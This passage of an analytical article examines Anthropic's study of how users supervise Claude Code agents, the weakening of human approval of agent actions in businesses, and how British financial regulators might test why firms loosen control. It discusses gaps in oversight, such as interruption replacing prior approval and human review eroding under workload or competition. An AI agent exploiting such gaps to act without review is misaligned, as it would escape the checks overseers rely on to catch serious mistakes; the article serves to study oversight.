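Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace prior approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, and their more frequent interruptions suggest that they haven't just stopped paying attention. But users who approve every step can correct a mistake by refusing the next action, while those who have turned approval off can only interrupt. More interruptions may therefore show that users supervise differently, without showing that they catch as many mistakes.

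The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so even someone who joined on the first day would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use the agent this often may have been more willing to trust it from the start. To show that experience changed them, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session.

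Evidence from inside Anthropic fits the idea of earned trust better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these users work for the company that makes Claude Code, and Claude itself classified the tasks as successful or not.

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. An insurer might like a claims agent that did the same, but this is useful only if the agent asks at the right moments, which Anthropic says Claude may not do.

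### Little agent use in finance and medicine

Anthropic also analysed 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, from businesses that build on its models. Nearly half were for software engineering. Finance made up no more than a few per cent, and health care isn't among the other main uses that Anthropic names. The riskier examples do include medical tasks. In one, agents retrieved patients' records on request and had little autonomy, scoring 3.2 on a ten-point scale. Agents trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

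Finance's share is small partly because Anthropic counted actions rather than completed jobs. If a coding job took 200 actions and an insurance claim took five, coding would account for 98% of the actions even if agents did equal numbers of each. The data also come from one company's models, and a bank may have people reviewing an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

Claude estimated that 73% of the actions had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It also doesn't show that people authorised that many actions in advance.

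Results from programmers may not carry over to doctors or bankers. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and can usually undo a change. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, which could make trust grow more slowly. If the pattern did carry over, a rule requiring approval of every action would become more of a nuisance as staff gained experience.

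### Why firms loosen control

JumpCloud reports that the share of organisations requiring human review of high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The company sells software for controlling access to business systems, so it benefits if customers worry about poorly controlled AI. A fall that fast could also reflect a change in who answered the survey, unless the same organisations took part both times. The figure isn't specific to regulated industries, and it contrasts sharply with the caution of British financial firms.

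If the fall is real, firms may have come to trust AI more, or they may have feared falling behind competitors. Six months is long enough to collect a useful record on a task that an agent performs thousands of times, but very short for judging the risk of rare, serious mistakes, which are the reason for reviewing high-risk actions. Loosening review that fast across many organisations therefore looks more like a response to competitive pressure than a sign of earned trust, but this is a guess from the timing.

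British banks compete with general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which around 26% of people trust for financial advice, according to the UK government. Banks can't offer equivalent services because personal advice is regulated. This gives them a reason to want more freedom for their own AI, even if its record hasn't improved, and stricter rules for their rivals. The government has recommended that the FCA review the matter.

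Firms may also loosen control because there is too much to approve, so an agent could gain autonomy without anyone deciding that its performance justified this. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, although caution would suggest the opposite. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that agents were making it harder to keep a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

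Firms' records could help distinguish between these explanations. If trust is the cause, a bank should loosen control over a task after its own reviewers have found few mistakes, and tighten it again after a bad error. If competition is the cause, the bank should loosen control soon after its rivals do, whatever its own error rate. If the volume of work is the cause, it should loosen control when the review queue grows. The Bank of England and the FCA could follow Utah's example and ask in their next survey when each change in supervision happened, what results triggered it, and how long the review queue was at the time.
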